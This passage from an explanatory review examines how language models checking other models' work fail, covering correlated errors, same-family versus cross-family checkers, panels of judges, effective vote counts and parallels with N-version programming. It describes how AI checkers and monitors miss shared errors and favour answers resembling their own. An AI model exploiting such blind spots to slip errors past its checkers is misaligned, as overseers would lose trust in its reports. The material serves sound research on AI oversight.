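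Much of the harm came from rejecting correct solutions. In graph colouring, GPT-4 accepted only 6.5% of wrong solutions, but it also rejected 113 of 118 correct ones and often replaced them with worse ones. In ordinary Blocksworld it accepted most correct plans, and self-critique helped. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an overly strict checker can ruin correct work, but weak evidence about shared mistakes, which would lead the checker to accept wrong solutions.

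Another reason newer models gain almost nothing from a separate self-check is apparently that they already check their work as they solve. The errors left are then ones their own checking has missed. Lu and colleagues searched models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong". The phrases appeared in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of those by the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models. A phrase search can't show that a model really checked anything, but the explanation fits the pattern of gains.

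### How often two models miss the same error

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the arithmetic for a pair of models. False agreement (FA) is the share of false claims that both models accept. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares that each accepts on its own, and let *r* be the correlation between their errors on those claims. Then

FA = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) · *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

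The formula follows from the definition of correlation. If each model scores 1 when it accepts a false claim and 0 when it rejects it, the covariance of the two scores is FA − *p*₁*p*₂, the rate at which both accept minus the rate expected if they erred independently. The correlation is that covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, each of which is √[*p*(1 − *p*)] for that model's *p*. Rearranging gives the formula.

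If one checker accepts 10% of false claims, another accepts 5%, and their errors are independent, both will accept 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%, of false claims. If their errors have correlation ρ, this share rises by ρ × √(0.10 × 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 0.065ρ, so each 0.1 of correlation adds about 0.65 percentage points. The share can't exceed 5%, because the better checker accepts no more than that.

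| Error correlation | False claims that both accept | Share of the weaker checker's missed errors that the better one catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% | 95% |
| 0.26 | 2.2% | 78% |
| 0.36 | 2.9% | 71% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 5.0% | 50% |

The last column shows that a checker's overall catch rate overstates the share of errors it catches when it runs after another checker. The better checker rejects 95% of all false claims, but at a correlation of 0.26 it rejects only 78% of the false claims that the weaker one has accepted.

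Error rates matter as much as correlation. Suppose a team has a checker that accepts 10% of false claims and wants to add a second. A model from the same family accepts 5% of false claims, and its correlation with the first checker is 0.36, so both checkers would accept 2.9% of false claims. A model from another family has a lower correlation, 0.26, but accepts 10% of false claims, so both would accept 3.3%. The model from the other family would be the better choice only if it accepted fewer than about 7.7% of false claims.

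### Same family or a different one

Lu and colleagues compared three kinds of checker on nine sets of problems, from Sudoku and school mathematics to factual questions. The checker was the author model itself, another model from its family (a set of related models, usually from one company and in several sizes), or a model from a different family. Verifier gains were largest when the checker came from a different family and smallest when the model checked itself. Better solvers accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family than weaker solvers did, but slightly fewer from other families.

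Training models to reason widened this difference. Lu and colleagues compared two generations of Qwen models before and after that training. Afterward, the models accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from checking themselves, but they became better at checking answers from other model families.

Family is also only a rough guide to how similar two models' solutions are. The researchers used a separate program to turn each solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar the two models' solutions were. The checker accepted more wrong answers when its own solutions were more similar to the author model's, even when the two models came from different families. This is probably because a checker is more likely to accept reasoning similar to what it would have produced itself.

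Gorbett and colleagues found much less benefit from mixing families. They had 15 open models from five families judge true and false claims from five existing datasets, which gave 498 combinations of model pair and dataset. Each model answered yes or no without reasoning first. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal state whether a claim is true, and used two kinds to compare families.

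| Type of probe | Correlation, same family | Correlation, different families | False agreement, same family | False agreement, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

With both probes, errors were less correlated between models from different families, but false agreement fell by less than a point with one probe and rose slightly with the other. This was partly because two of the five families had only one model each. Those models were less accurate than average and could appear only in cross-family pairs. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, false agreement was 8.4% for both kinds of pair with logistic probes, and still 9.8% and 8.9% with mass-mean probes. False agreement varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%.

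The formula explains why lower correlation helped so little. With mass-mean probes, average false agreement was 9.1%, and 5.4 points of that would have occurred even if errors were independent. A modest drop in correlation affects only the other 3.7 points. Accuracy had more effect. When the researchers made the models' written answers accept claims as often as the probes did, their false agreement was 13.3%. Almost all of the probes' advantage came from making fewer errors, since their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers.

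The two studies report different quantities, but that alone doesn't explain the disagreement. In the mass-mean comparison without the single-model families, each probe accepted about 21% of false claims. Dividing false agreement by that rate suggests that a second probe missed roughly 46% of the errors the first one missed when both came from the same family, and 43% when they came from different families. Using a different family therefore helped only slightly, even on a measure close to the one Lu and colleagues used.

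A more important difference is what the models were given. In the study by Lu and colleagues, the checker judged an answer from the author model, so a similar checker could make the same mistake in the same way. Gorbett and colleagues used claims that none of the models had written, which removes any bias towards a familiar solution. They warn that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's output.

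The two studies also used different tasks. Lu and colleagues let checkers reason before giving a verdict, and the gains were largest in mathematics and logic. A checker can confirm a Sudoku solution by inspecting its rows, columns and boxes, even if it could not have solved the puzzle. Confirming a factual claim usually takes the same knowledge as producing it, so using models from different companies helps little when both lack the same fact. Most of the claims in the other study were questions of fact or reading comprehension, and the models had no chance to reason first.

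Both results can therefore hold. Switching families is a sensible default when one model checks another's reasoning, but a checker from a different family can still miss many errors. A team can compare candidate checkers by collecting wrong answers from the author model and counting how many each checker accepts. The test also needs some correct answers, because otherwise a checker that rejects everything would get a perfect score.

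### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues devised a partial workaround, which they call the consistency floor. It uses pairs of claims where exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72".

Each model judges the two claims separately. A model that accepts both contradicts itself, since one of the claims must be false. If two models each accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one, whichever it is. The consistency floor is the fraction of pairs where this happens. The rate of false agreement can't be lower than this, because the models falsely agree on every such pair.

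In the researchers' example, two models judge 100 pairs of claims, each with one true claim and one false claim. Both models accept the false claim in 10 pairs, so false agreement is 10%. In 6 of those 10 pairs, both models also accept the true claim. Anyone can count these 6 without knowing any arithmetic, because two models that accept both claims in a pair must have accepted the false one. False agreement is therefore known to be at least 6%.

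The other 4 shared errors go undetected. Suppose both models accept that sixty-one is larger and reject that it is smaller. Their verdicts are wrong but consistent, and they would be the same if sixty-one really were larger, so no further statistics on the verdicts alone can separate the two cases. Similarly, repeated sampling misses self-consistent errors because it detects mistakes only through instability in a model's answers.

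The floor may therefore be least informative for the models that seem most dependable. On the datasets where the researchers could build such pairs, it captured 71% to 98% of the false agreement in models' written answers, partly because the models tended to say yes to everything. Correcting for this tendency lowered the range to 30% to 78%. Probes trained on both claims of each pair rarely contradicted themselves, and the floor captured only 5% to 39% of the probes' false agreement on three of the four datasets. A high floor proves that two models share errors, but a floor near zero could mean either that they share few errors or that their shared errors are consistent.

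The guarantee also requires pairs in which exactly one claim can be true. "The drug raises blood pressure" and "the drug lowers blood pressure" may both be true of different patients, in which case a model that accepts both has made no mistake. A team would have to write the opposite of each claim, or have a model write it, and then check that the pair meets this requirement.

Low confidence can point to some of the errors that the floor misses. Gorbett and colleagues took the claims that two probes had both accepted and ranked them by how close the less certain probe had come to rejecting each one. With mass-mean probes, 23% of the least certain tenth were false, compared with 10% of all jointly accepted claims, so a reviewer who started with that tenth would find errors more than twice as fast as one who picked at random. The researchers also trained classifiers to spot shared errors. These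 did better on familiar data but often worse on datasets they had not seen, so a team should test such a classifier on its own material first.

### Why models share errors

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models come from three different companies, yet their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. That number exaggerates how much the models have in common. Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome (0 or 1), so the models' errors on a question all include the same outcome. Two forecasters who always said roughly 50%, with small unrelated variations, would have almost perfectly correlated errors. However, all three models did share a bias toward overestimating how often events would happen.

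Spiro suggests three causes: overlapping training text, similar training on human feedback, and the same basic architecture. The experiment could not separate them, but other studies give some indication of how each contributes.

Training text can spread a popular misconception to many models. In the study by Tan and colleagues, a model asked for the lightest widely used structural metal repeatedly answered aluminium instead of magnesium, the correct answer. The researchers found the same mistake in blogs and informal articles and suggest such text as a plausible source, though they could not inspect the training data. If they are right, a person who has read the same articles may also miss the error.

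The evidence on architecture and training methods comes from leaderboards, which publish many models' answers to the same questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed two of them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

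On Hugging Face's leaderboard, agreement on wrong answers was about 7 points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same base architecture. On HELM, sharing a company added only 2 points, while agreement was about 13 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Two HELM models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Choosing one to check the other because they come from different companies would help almost nothing.

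Errors can also coincide without shared training, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models each get 2% of easy questions wrong and 38% of hard ones, and half of the questions are hard. Each model is wrong 20% of the time overall. If their errors are independent within each group, both are wrong on 0.04% of easy questions and 14.4% of hard ones, or 7.2% on average. If their errors were independent across all questions, both would be wrong on only 4%. The difference in difficulty alone produces an error correlation of 0.20.

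Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, so two unrelated models may pick the same one more often than if they chose at random. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), all 32 models disagreed with the human label on 38 items of one reading test. Independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item, but the clustering could also arise because some items are harder than others.

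The remedy for an error that both models miss depends on its cause. A checker trained on different text might correct a popular misconception, but it won't necessarily help with a question that is hard for every model. For those questions, the checker usually needs more evidence, such as a source document or the result of running the code.

### More capable models and more similar mistakes

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They grouped the models by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in the same group. Their similarity measure corrects for the agreement expected by chance between accurate models, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. By this measure, more capable models made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues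 found the same trend after accounting for company, architecture and size.

Such similarity distorts the scores that models give each other. In one comparison by Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B judged free-text answers without an answer key. It marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model's accuracy was 41% and the Llama model's was 51%, so the judge had rated the weaker model higher. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

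Kim and colleagues used a strong model as a judge, with its own answers as the answer key. The judge overrated weaker models because it counted their wrong answers as correct when they matched its own. It underrated stronger models because it marked down their correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

The size of the trend depends on how researchers allow for difficulty. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty did not explain the rise. But *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) reports that estimates of excess agreement shrank greatly or even reversed once a statistical model accounted for each question's difficulty. Those estimates also depended on which language models the researchers included, because they inferred difficulty from the same models' answers. Strong evidence shows that models' errors coincide more often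 than they would if independent, but the evidence that this happens because models are becoming alike is weaker.

Newer models show the pattern most clearly when several copies of one model do the same job. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) used the cooperative card game Hanabi, in which players give each other hints about their cards. Each player followed one of two hinting conventions, and models had to identify it from a record of the opening rounds. For players who had received a hint, and so had revealed some evidence, GPT-5.4-mini was wrong 32% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong 11% of the time. The chance that three copies of the same model were all wrong fell much less, from 16% to 9%. With independent errors, it would have fallen from 3.4% to 0.15%.

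When one answer from GPT-5.4-mini was wrong, three more attempts were also all wrong 41% of the time. For Opus 5.5, the figure was 78%. The better model had mostly eliminated errors that varied between attempts, which matches what Tan and colleagues found in much older models. Telling Opus 5.5 to reason at maximum effort made its answers 13 times as long but no more accurate on these players, and its attempts still failed together just as often.

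Beaumaster and Schrater also estimated how much of this overlap came from difficulty, and found that differences between players explained most of it. After they accounted for difficulty and overall accuracy, copies of Opus 5.5 still failed together 1.66 times as often as expected, while copies of GPT-5.4-mini showed no excess. Groups of different Claude models also showed no excess, though they still shared the difficulty. They failed together 7.5% of the time, compared with 9.0% for copies of Opus 5.5, even though their members were less accurate on average. Using different models from one company can therefore make failures somewhat more independent.

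Rough numerical estimates, such as guessing a quantity to the nearest power of ten, show a similar contrast. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of two answers from the same small model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from different models. The errors of two models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than those of two models from different families. Mistakes in the answer key can make models appear to share errors, but removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect reference answers changed the models' average shared error by only about 5%.

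Beaumaster and Schrater studied what makes people's errors coincide, using a forecasting tournament whose organisers had randomly assigned participants to different kinds of training. Forecasters with the same training were wrong together no more often than those with different training, after adjusting for difficulty and skill. But pairs on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams. The organisers may not have assigned teams at random, so something other than the shared forecasts may explain the difference. Still, the result is a reason to hide the first verdict from a second checker, which takes no extra work and removes one way for an error to spread.

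## How much a panel of several models adds

In a panel, several checkers judge the same item, and a fixed rule, most commonly a majority vote, combines their verdicts into one. A team whose two checkers often miss the same errors may hope that a panel of five or nine will do better. The argument for majority voting goes back to 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet studied how likely a group is to reach the right decision.

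### The jury theorem

The Condorcet jury theorem concerns a yes-or-no question. If each voter is right more than half the time and the voters' errors are independent, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the number of voters grows, and it approaches certainty. For an odd number *k* of voters who are each right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

*P* = the sum, for *j* from (*k* + 1)/2 to *k*, of C(*k*, *j*) *p*^*j* (1 − *p*)^(*k* − *j*)

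where C(*k*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* voters out of *k*. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time with three voters, 90.1% with nine and 97.4% with 21.

A panel of checkers can fail either condition. The theorem applies separately to a checker's catch rate and to the share of correct work it accepts. In Kong and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 37.9% of invalid proofs. A majority of three independent checkers with that catch rate would catch 32.2%, and a majority of nine only 22.4%. When each checker misses most errors, majority voting lets more of them through, because most of the checkers must notice an error for the panel to catch it.

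The independence condition is harder to meet. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) discusses the theorem for models that select papers for literature reviews, and warns that the models' errors are probably correlated. It also points out that two models can't settle a disagreement by majority vote. A team with two checkers can only refer disagreements to someone else or accept one checker's verdict.

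### Three verdicts, several rules

Suppose three independent checkers each catch 70% of errors and reject 5% of correct work. Under majority voting, an error gets through if at least two checkers miss it, so the panel catches 78.4% of errors. If the panel rejects on any objection, an error gets through only if all three miss it. That happens 2.7% of the time (0.3³), so the panel catches 97.3%. But it also rejects 14.3% of correct work, up from 5% for a single checker, because any of the three can reject it by mistake.

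A panel adds less if its checkers share a blind spot. Suppose 20% of errors are invisible to all three, perhaps because the evidence isn't in the text. If each checker still catches 70% of all errors, it must catch 87.5% of the visible ones. Even if their verdicts on the visible errors are independent, the any-objection rule now catches 0.8 × (1 − 0.125³), or 79.8%, of all errors. Adding more checkers with the same blind spot could not raise this above 80%.

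| Rule | Catch rate, independent errors | Catch rate, 20% of errors invisible | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 70.0% | 70.0% | 5.0% |
| Reject if at least two object | 78.4% | 76.6% | 0.7% |
| Reject if any objects | 97.3% | 79.8% | 14.3% |
| Reject only if all three object | 34.3% | 53.6% | 0.01% |

The blind spot removes most of the advantage of the any-objection rule. In a batch of 10,000 items with 1,000 errors, the rule misses 202 errors, compared with 234 for majority voting. It also rejects about 1,220 more correct items, which shrinks the accepted set so much that the escape rate is about 2.5% under both rules. If the models' mistakes were independent, the any-objection rule would have an escape rate of 0.35%.

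Testing the checkers one at a time would not reveal this, since each catches 70% in both cases. The team has to run them on the same set of known errors and count the errors that all three miss.

When there are no known errors to test checkers against, the overlap between their findings gives some information about how much they missed. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) describes a hypothetical conference where three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 papers, and experts accept 120 of those. With no assumption about how the reviewers' errors are related, those 120 could be from 13% to 100% of the acceptable papers.

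To narrow the range, the paper looks at the acceptable papers that the third reviewer did not nominate. The first reviewer alone found 30 of them, the second alone found 30, and both found 6. If these two reviewers worked independently, they both missed about 30 × 30 / 6 = 150. More realistically, they tend to find the same papers, in which case they missed even more. The panel therefore found at most 120 of 270 acceptable papers, or 44%. The same calculation would work for reviewers looking for faults in a program. Because it gives only a minimum for the number missed, it can show that a panel performs poorly but can't confirm that one performs well.

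### Counting effective votes

A formula from survey statistics, which the statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965, summarises how much correlated errors reduce the value of a panel. Let *k* be the number of judges and *r* the average correlation between the errors of two judges. The effective number of votes is

*n*_eff = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

The average of *n* independent measurements, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/*n*. If *k* measurements, also with variance σ², are correlated so that each pair has correlation *r*, their average has variance σ²[1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]/*k*. Setting the two variances equal and solving for *n* gives the formula.

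Nine judges with an error correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. At the same correlation, five judges are equivalent to 1.95 votes and 32 judges to 2.44. Adding more judges can't raise the number above 1/*r*, which is 2.56 here.

Estimating how much a panel adds requires the correlation between the judges' errors, not between their verdicts. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used a three-model panel to decide whether reviews had found errors that the researchers had planted in papers. The judges had a list of those errors, and their verdicts correlated at 0.90 to 0.93. When a similar panel judged whether other criticisms were valid, without an answer key, the correlations were 0.32 to 0.58. The first panel probably agreed so often because its members were usually right, so its high agreement is weak evidence about whether they made the same mistakes.

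### Nine judges from seven families

The figure of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families, mainly on three natural language inference datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether one statement implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two explanations. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the most common label as correct. A fourth test used RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses.

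For comparison, Kohli simulated judges with the same kinds of error who voted independently. The simulation allowed for some items being harder than others.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Independent judges (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main set) | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
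| RewardBench | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

The panel did only slightly better than its best member on the main set and worse on the others. But a team can't know which judge is best without a set of correct answers, so a panel may still be safer than picking one judge blindly.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items in the main set. If their errors were independent, there would be fewer than one such item. On 29 of the 51, the judges all gave the same wrong label, so there was no disagreement to reveal the error. The panel was unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of them.

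Disagreement was still a useful warning. When at least one judge dissented, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. Someone who reviewed every split decision would have seen about 251 of the panel's 280 wrong verdicts, but would have had to read 68% of all items.

More elaborate ways to combine the votes hardly helped. Giving more weight to more accurate judges raised accuracy on the main set from 72.0% to 72.2%, even though Kohli used correct labels to set the weights. The Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each judge's reliability from patterns of agreement, lowered accuracy to 70.7%. It can overrate judges that make the same errors. Across the four datasets, neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and the simulated independent judges. A third method, which used the correlations to set the weights, closed 21% on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority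 on AlphaNLI.

Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, raised the panel's score on the main set by 1.3 points. Removing any one of five other judges also helped. The three most similar pairs of judges each paired models from different companies, and a panel with one judge per family was worth only 1.93 independent votes.

### How far the two-vote result applies

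The items in the main set were unusually contentious. Kohli chose equal numbers of items with low, medium and high disagreement among the human annotators, and at least 80% of the annotators agreed on only 179 of the 1,000. If 45% of people choose one label and 40% another, nine models that choose the second all count as wrong, though many people would agree with them. On the items that all nine judges missed, about half of the wrong labels were "contradiction" where most people saw none. The models may share a broader definition of contradiction than most people use.

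Two of Kohli's results suggest that contentious items aren't the whole explanation. On the 179 clearest items, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. On RewardBench, where the correct answers did not depend on a vote among annotators, it was worth 1.99.

The simulation probably understates how much difficulty matters. Kohli measured difficulty by human disagreement and found that it explained 6.8% of the accuracy gap on the main set, or 13.5% with a finer division of the items. This measure misses items that people find easy but models find hard. The cause matters less than the result to a team deciding whether to pay for another judge, because an item that is hard for every model gets past the panel either way.

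The judges, which include GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, are also old by now, and in the main tests they answered with a single word. Asking them to reason first raised the error correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's value to 1.94 votes, but that may not hold for models trained to reason at length. Newer models may still make correlated errors, since Beaumaster and Schrater found clustered failures among copies of Claude Opus 5.5.

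### Larger panels and other ways to count

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* extended Kohli's test to 32 judges on the same three kinds of task. When scored only on whether each answer was right or wrong, the larger panel was worth 1.97 to 2.23 votes, no more than the panel of nine.

If 60% of people choose one label, 30% a second and 10% a third, a right-or-wrong count treats the second and third labels as the same mistake, although they depart from human opinion in different directions. The researchers therefore also compared the panel with randomly chosen people in two other ways. The panel matched the full spread of human labels as closely as 2.3 to 3.8 people would, depending on the dataset. Its departures from the human labels were as varied as those of 4.2 to 6.5 people.

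A panel thus has no single effective size. For catching errors, the right-or-wrong count is the most relevant of the three. A panel that estimates how a population would answer a survey question should use the second count. The variety count can be misleading by itself, because a more varied panel can also be further from human opinion, as the study shows.

The 32-judge study also found that replacing at most two judges could improve a panel made up of the five or seven most accurate. The swaps raised the variety count by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The judges removed ranked among the six most accurate, while their replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. The strongest judges evidently duplicated each other enough that a weaker but different one added slightly more. Because the accuracy gains are small, the result supports replacing redundant judges more than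 it supports choosing weak ones.

### A panel that did better than its members

In *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), a panel of 21 judges outscored each of its members. The researchers, who work at Amazon, built the panel from seven model families with three different prompts each to check labels for 12,726 artificial product listings. Each judge classified a claim about a listing, such as "colour: silver", as supported by the listing's text, contradicted by it or neither.

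The majority vote of 21 judges matched the reference labels on 95.0% of products, while accuracy for the model families ranged from 76% to 93%. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so by the Kish formula the 21 votes were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. Extra votes can therefore help even when the effective count is low. All 21 verdicts cost about two cents per product.

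The panel's lead is less certain than it looks, because the reference labels depended partly on the panel. The program that generated the listings also labeled each one. If the panel agreed with that label, as it did for 88.9% of products, the researchers accepted the label without review. An expert labeled the rest. A judge that correctly disagreed with a mistaken majority could therefore be marked wrong. The researchers estimate that 2.1% of the final labels are wrong and advise against drawing conclusions from differences of less than about two points, which is about the size of the panel's lead over the best family.

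They also had an expert audit 400 of the labels accepted without review. The expert overturned 12, all where the judges were split, and none of the 100 unanimous ones. With no errors in 100, the true error rate for unanimous labels could still be as high as 3%, well below the 9.1% that Kohli found. One reason is probably that the task leaves little room for interpretation, as when a product title mentions a "silver finish". Another is that these labels had passed two different checks, since the program had generated each listing to support or contradict the claim, and the judges had then read the finished text.

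### Programs written independently

Engineers faced the problem of shared errors long before language models. In N-version programming, which dates from the 1970s, separate programmers write several versions of a program from one specification. The versions run side by side, and a vote among their outputs decides each result. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), interest has revived because language models make extra versions cheap.

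*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether independently written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities, who were told not to discuss the work with each other, wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

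Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 expected if the programs failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests. Every shared fault that the researchers had identified affected programs from both universities, so using separate universities gave no protection.

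Knight and Leveson's counts also show how reliable a vote would have been. A vote among three of the 27 programs is unreliable whenever at least two of them fail. The table averages over all 2,925 possible groups of three.

| System | Failures per million tests |
|---|---|
| Average single program | 702 |
| Vote of three, if failures were independent | 1.1 |
| Vote of three, from the recorded failures | 37 |

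Voting would have cut failures by a factor of 19, but if the programs' errors had been independent, the factor would have been over 600. The Kish formula doesn't reveal this shortfall. The average error correlation between two programs was only about 0.02, so by the formula three programs would be equivalent to 2.9 independent votes. But when errors are very rare, even a tiny correlation can account for nearly all the joint failures. A team that needs to know how often a whole panel fails should count those cases directly.

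Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is sound in theory but goes wrong because computers have limited precision. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways. The researchers found that about half of all faults involved two or more programs, and that careful wording of the specification had not prevented these shared faults.

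The programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines) and all addressed the same problem, so Knight and Leveson did not claim that their numbers apply elsewhere. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini concluded in a 2001 review, *Modelling software design diversity*, that using different versions improves reliability, but that experts disagree about how much because the dependence between failures is hard to measure.

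### Why separate work still fails together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programmers who never communicate can produce programs that fail together. For each input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the share of all programmers whose program would fail on it. Two programs written separately both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over the inputs that occur in use,

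chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the rate expected under independence. The variance is zero if every input is equally difficult and positive otherwise, so when some inputs are harder than others, separately written programs will fail together more often than that rate.

In the earlier example of easy and hard questions, the error rates of 2% and 38% have a variance of 0.18², or 3.2%. Adding that to the 4% expected under independence gives the 7.2% of questions that both models get wrong, an overlap that keeping the models apart can't remove.

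### Reviewers who read one another

Letting checkers see each other's verdicts also makes them more likely to miss the same errors. In the earlier example, three independent checkers each catch 70% of errors and the panel rejects on any objection, so it misses 2.7% of errors. Suppose the second and third checkers now read the first verdict before giving their own, and each drops half of its objections when the first checker accepts the work. Each then catches only 35% of the errors the first checker missed, and the share that all three miss rises to 0.3 × 0.65², or 12.7%. The panel's verdicts also appear more unanimous than before.

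Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #20* (2026) describes a December 2026 study by Wei and colleagues that looked for this effect in scientific peer review. Eight models from different families reviewed 1,404 papers submitted to machine-learning conferences. As a panel, they agreed with human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would. After the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human reviewers' ratings, so their agreement became a worse guide to whether they were right.

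Wei and colleagues also asked nine models to decide whether to accept papers based on their reviews. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, compared with 5.8% when they read human reviews. The conferences had presumably used the human reviews to reach their decisions, so the gap doesn't show that the AI reviews led to worse decisions. The result does show that nine models can agree on a verdict largely because they all read the same material. The eight AI reviews together also left out 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised, and the nine models could hardly make up for that.

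Human reviewers influence each other too. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) cites an analysis of ICLR conference reviews that authors had replied to. Of the reviewers who scored a paper below its average, 62.8% later raised their score, compared with 20.2% of those who scored above it. Some of the low scorers may have found the authors' reply convincing, so peer pressure may not explain the whole shift.

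Discussion can still be worthwhile. In *TASTE*, it made the researchers' strong confidence more informative. The safest order is for each checker to record its verdict and reasons before the panel compares them. The team can then count the original verdicts as separate votes and use the discussion to test which objections hold up. It should not treat agreement after the discussion as several independent confirmations.

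### What makes another checker worth adding

The variance term in Eckhardt and Lee's formula assumes that all developers work the same way and so find the same inputs hard. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the model to versions developed by different methods and shows that this makes joint failures less likely. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* shows that deliberately different designs can in theory fail together less often than if their failures were independent, when the cases that are hard for one method are easy for the other. If one checker misses 2% of the errors in one half of the items and 38% in the other half, and a second checker has the opposite pattern, both miss the same error only 0.02 × 0.38, or 0.76%, of the time, compared with 0.20 × 0.20, or 4%, if their misses were independent.

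Changing the prompt does little to create such differences. Rewording it or reversing the order of the labels left Kohli's panel worth 2.15 to 2.17 votes. In SynthAVE, three model families with one prompt each reached 91.8%, compared with 89.9% for one family with three prompts. Different families seem to help somewhat more than different prompts, but in both cases the judges read the same text for the same purpose.

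Adding a checker that uses different evidence can help much more than adding another of the same kind. The panel with the blind spot catches 79.8% of errors when it rejects on any objection, and a fourth checker of the same kind would raise that to just under 80%. Suppose the team instead adds a checker that catches only 40% of errors but isn't affected by the blind spot, perhaps because it consults the original records. If its misses are independent of the others', the panel now catches 87.9%. Assuming both candidates reject 5% of correct work, they add the same number of false alarms. It is therefore better to compare candidates by how many of the panel's missed errors they catch, which can't be determined from their overall catch rates.

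In SynthAVE, Scarinci and colleagues compared a panel's verdict with a label produced in a different way, and the two disagreed on 11% of products. They estimated that those products contained about 78% of the errors in the original labels. In Kohli's test, an expert would have had to read 68% of the items to see 90% of the panel's errors, because disagreement among similar judges was a much less specific signal. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but checking one source against another clearly directed the experts' time better.

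One checker could compare a report with its sources while another recalculates its figures with a program, and a third could judge a code change without seeing the author's explanation. Running the code adds evidence that rereading it can't. Checkers can also have different tasks, like the four that Sheng and colleagues used for different flaws in a proof. Majority voting is the wrong rule for such a panel, because three checkers that weren't looking for a calculation error would outvote the one that found it. Each checker should be able to block the work over a problem in its own area, and the team has to keep false alarms rare enough that people continue to investigate alarms.

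## Checks by running code and by formal proof

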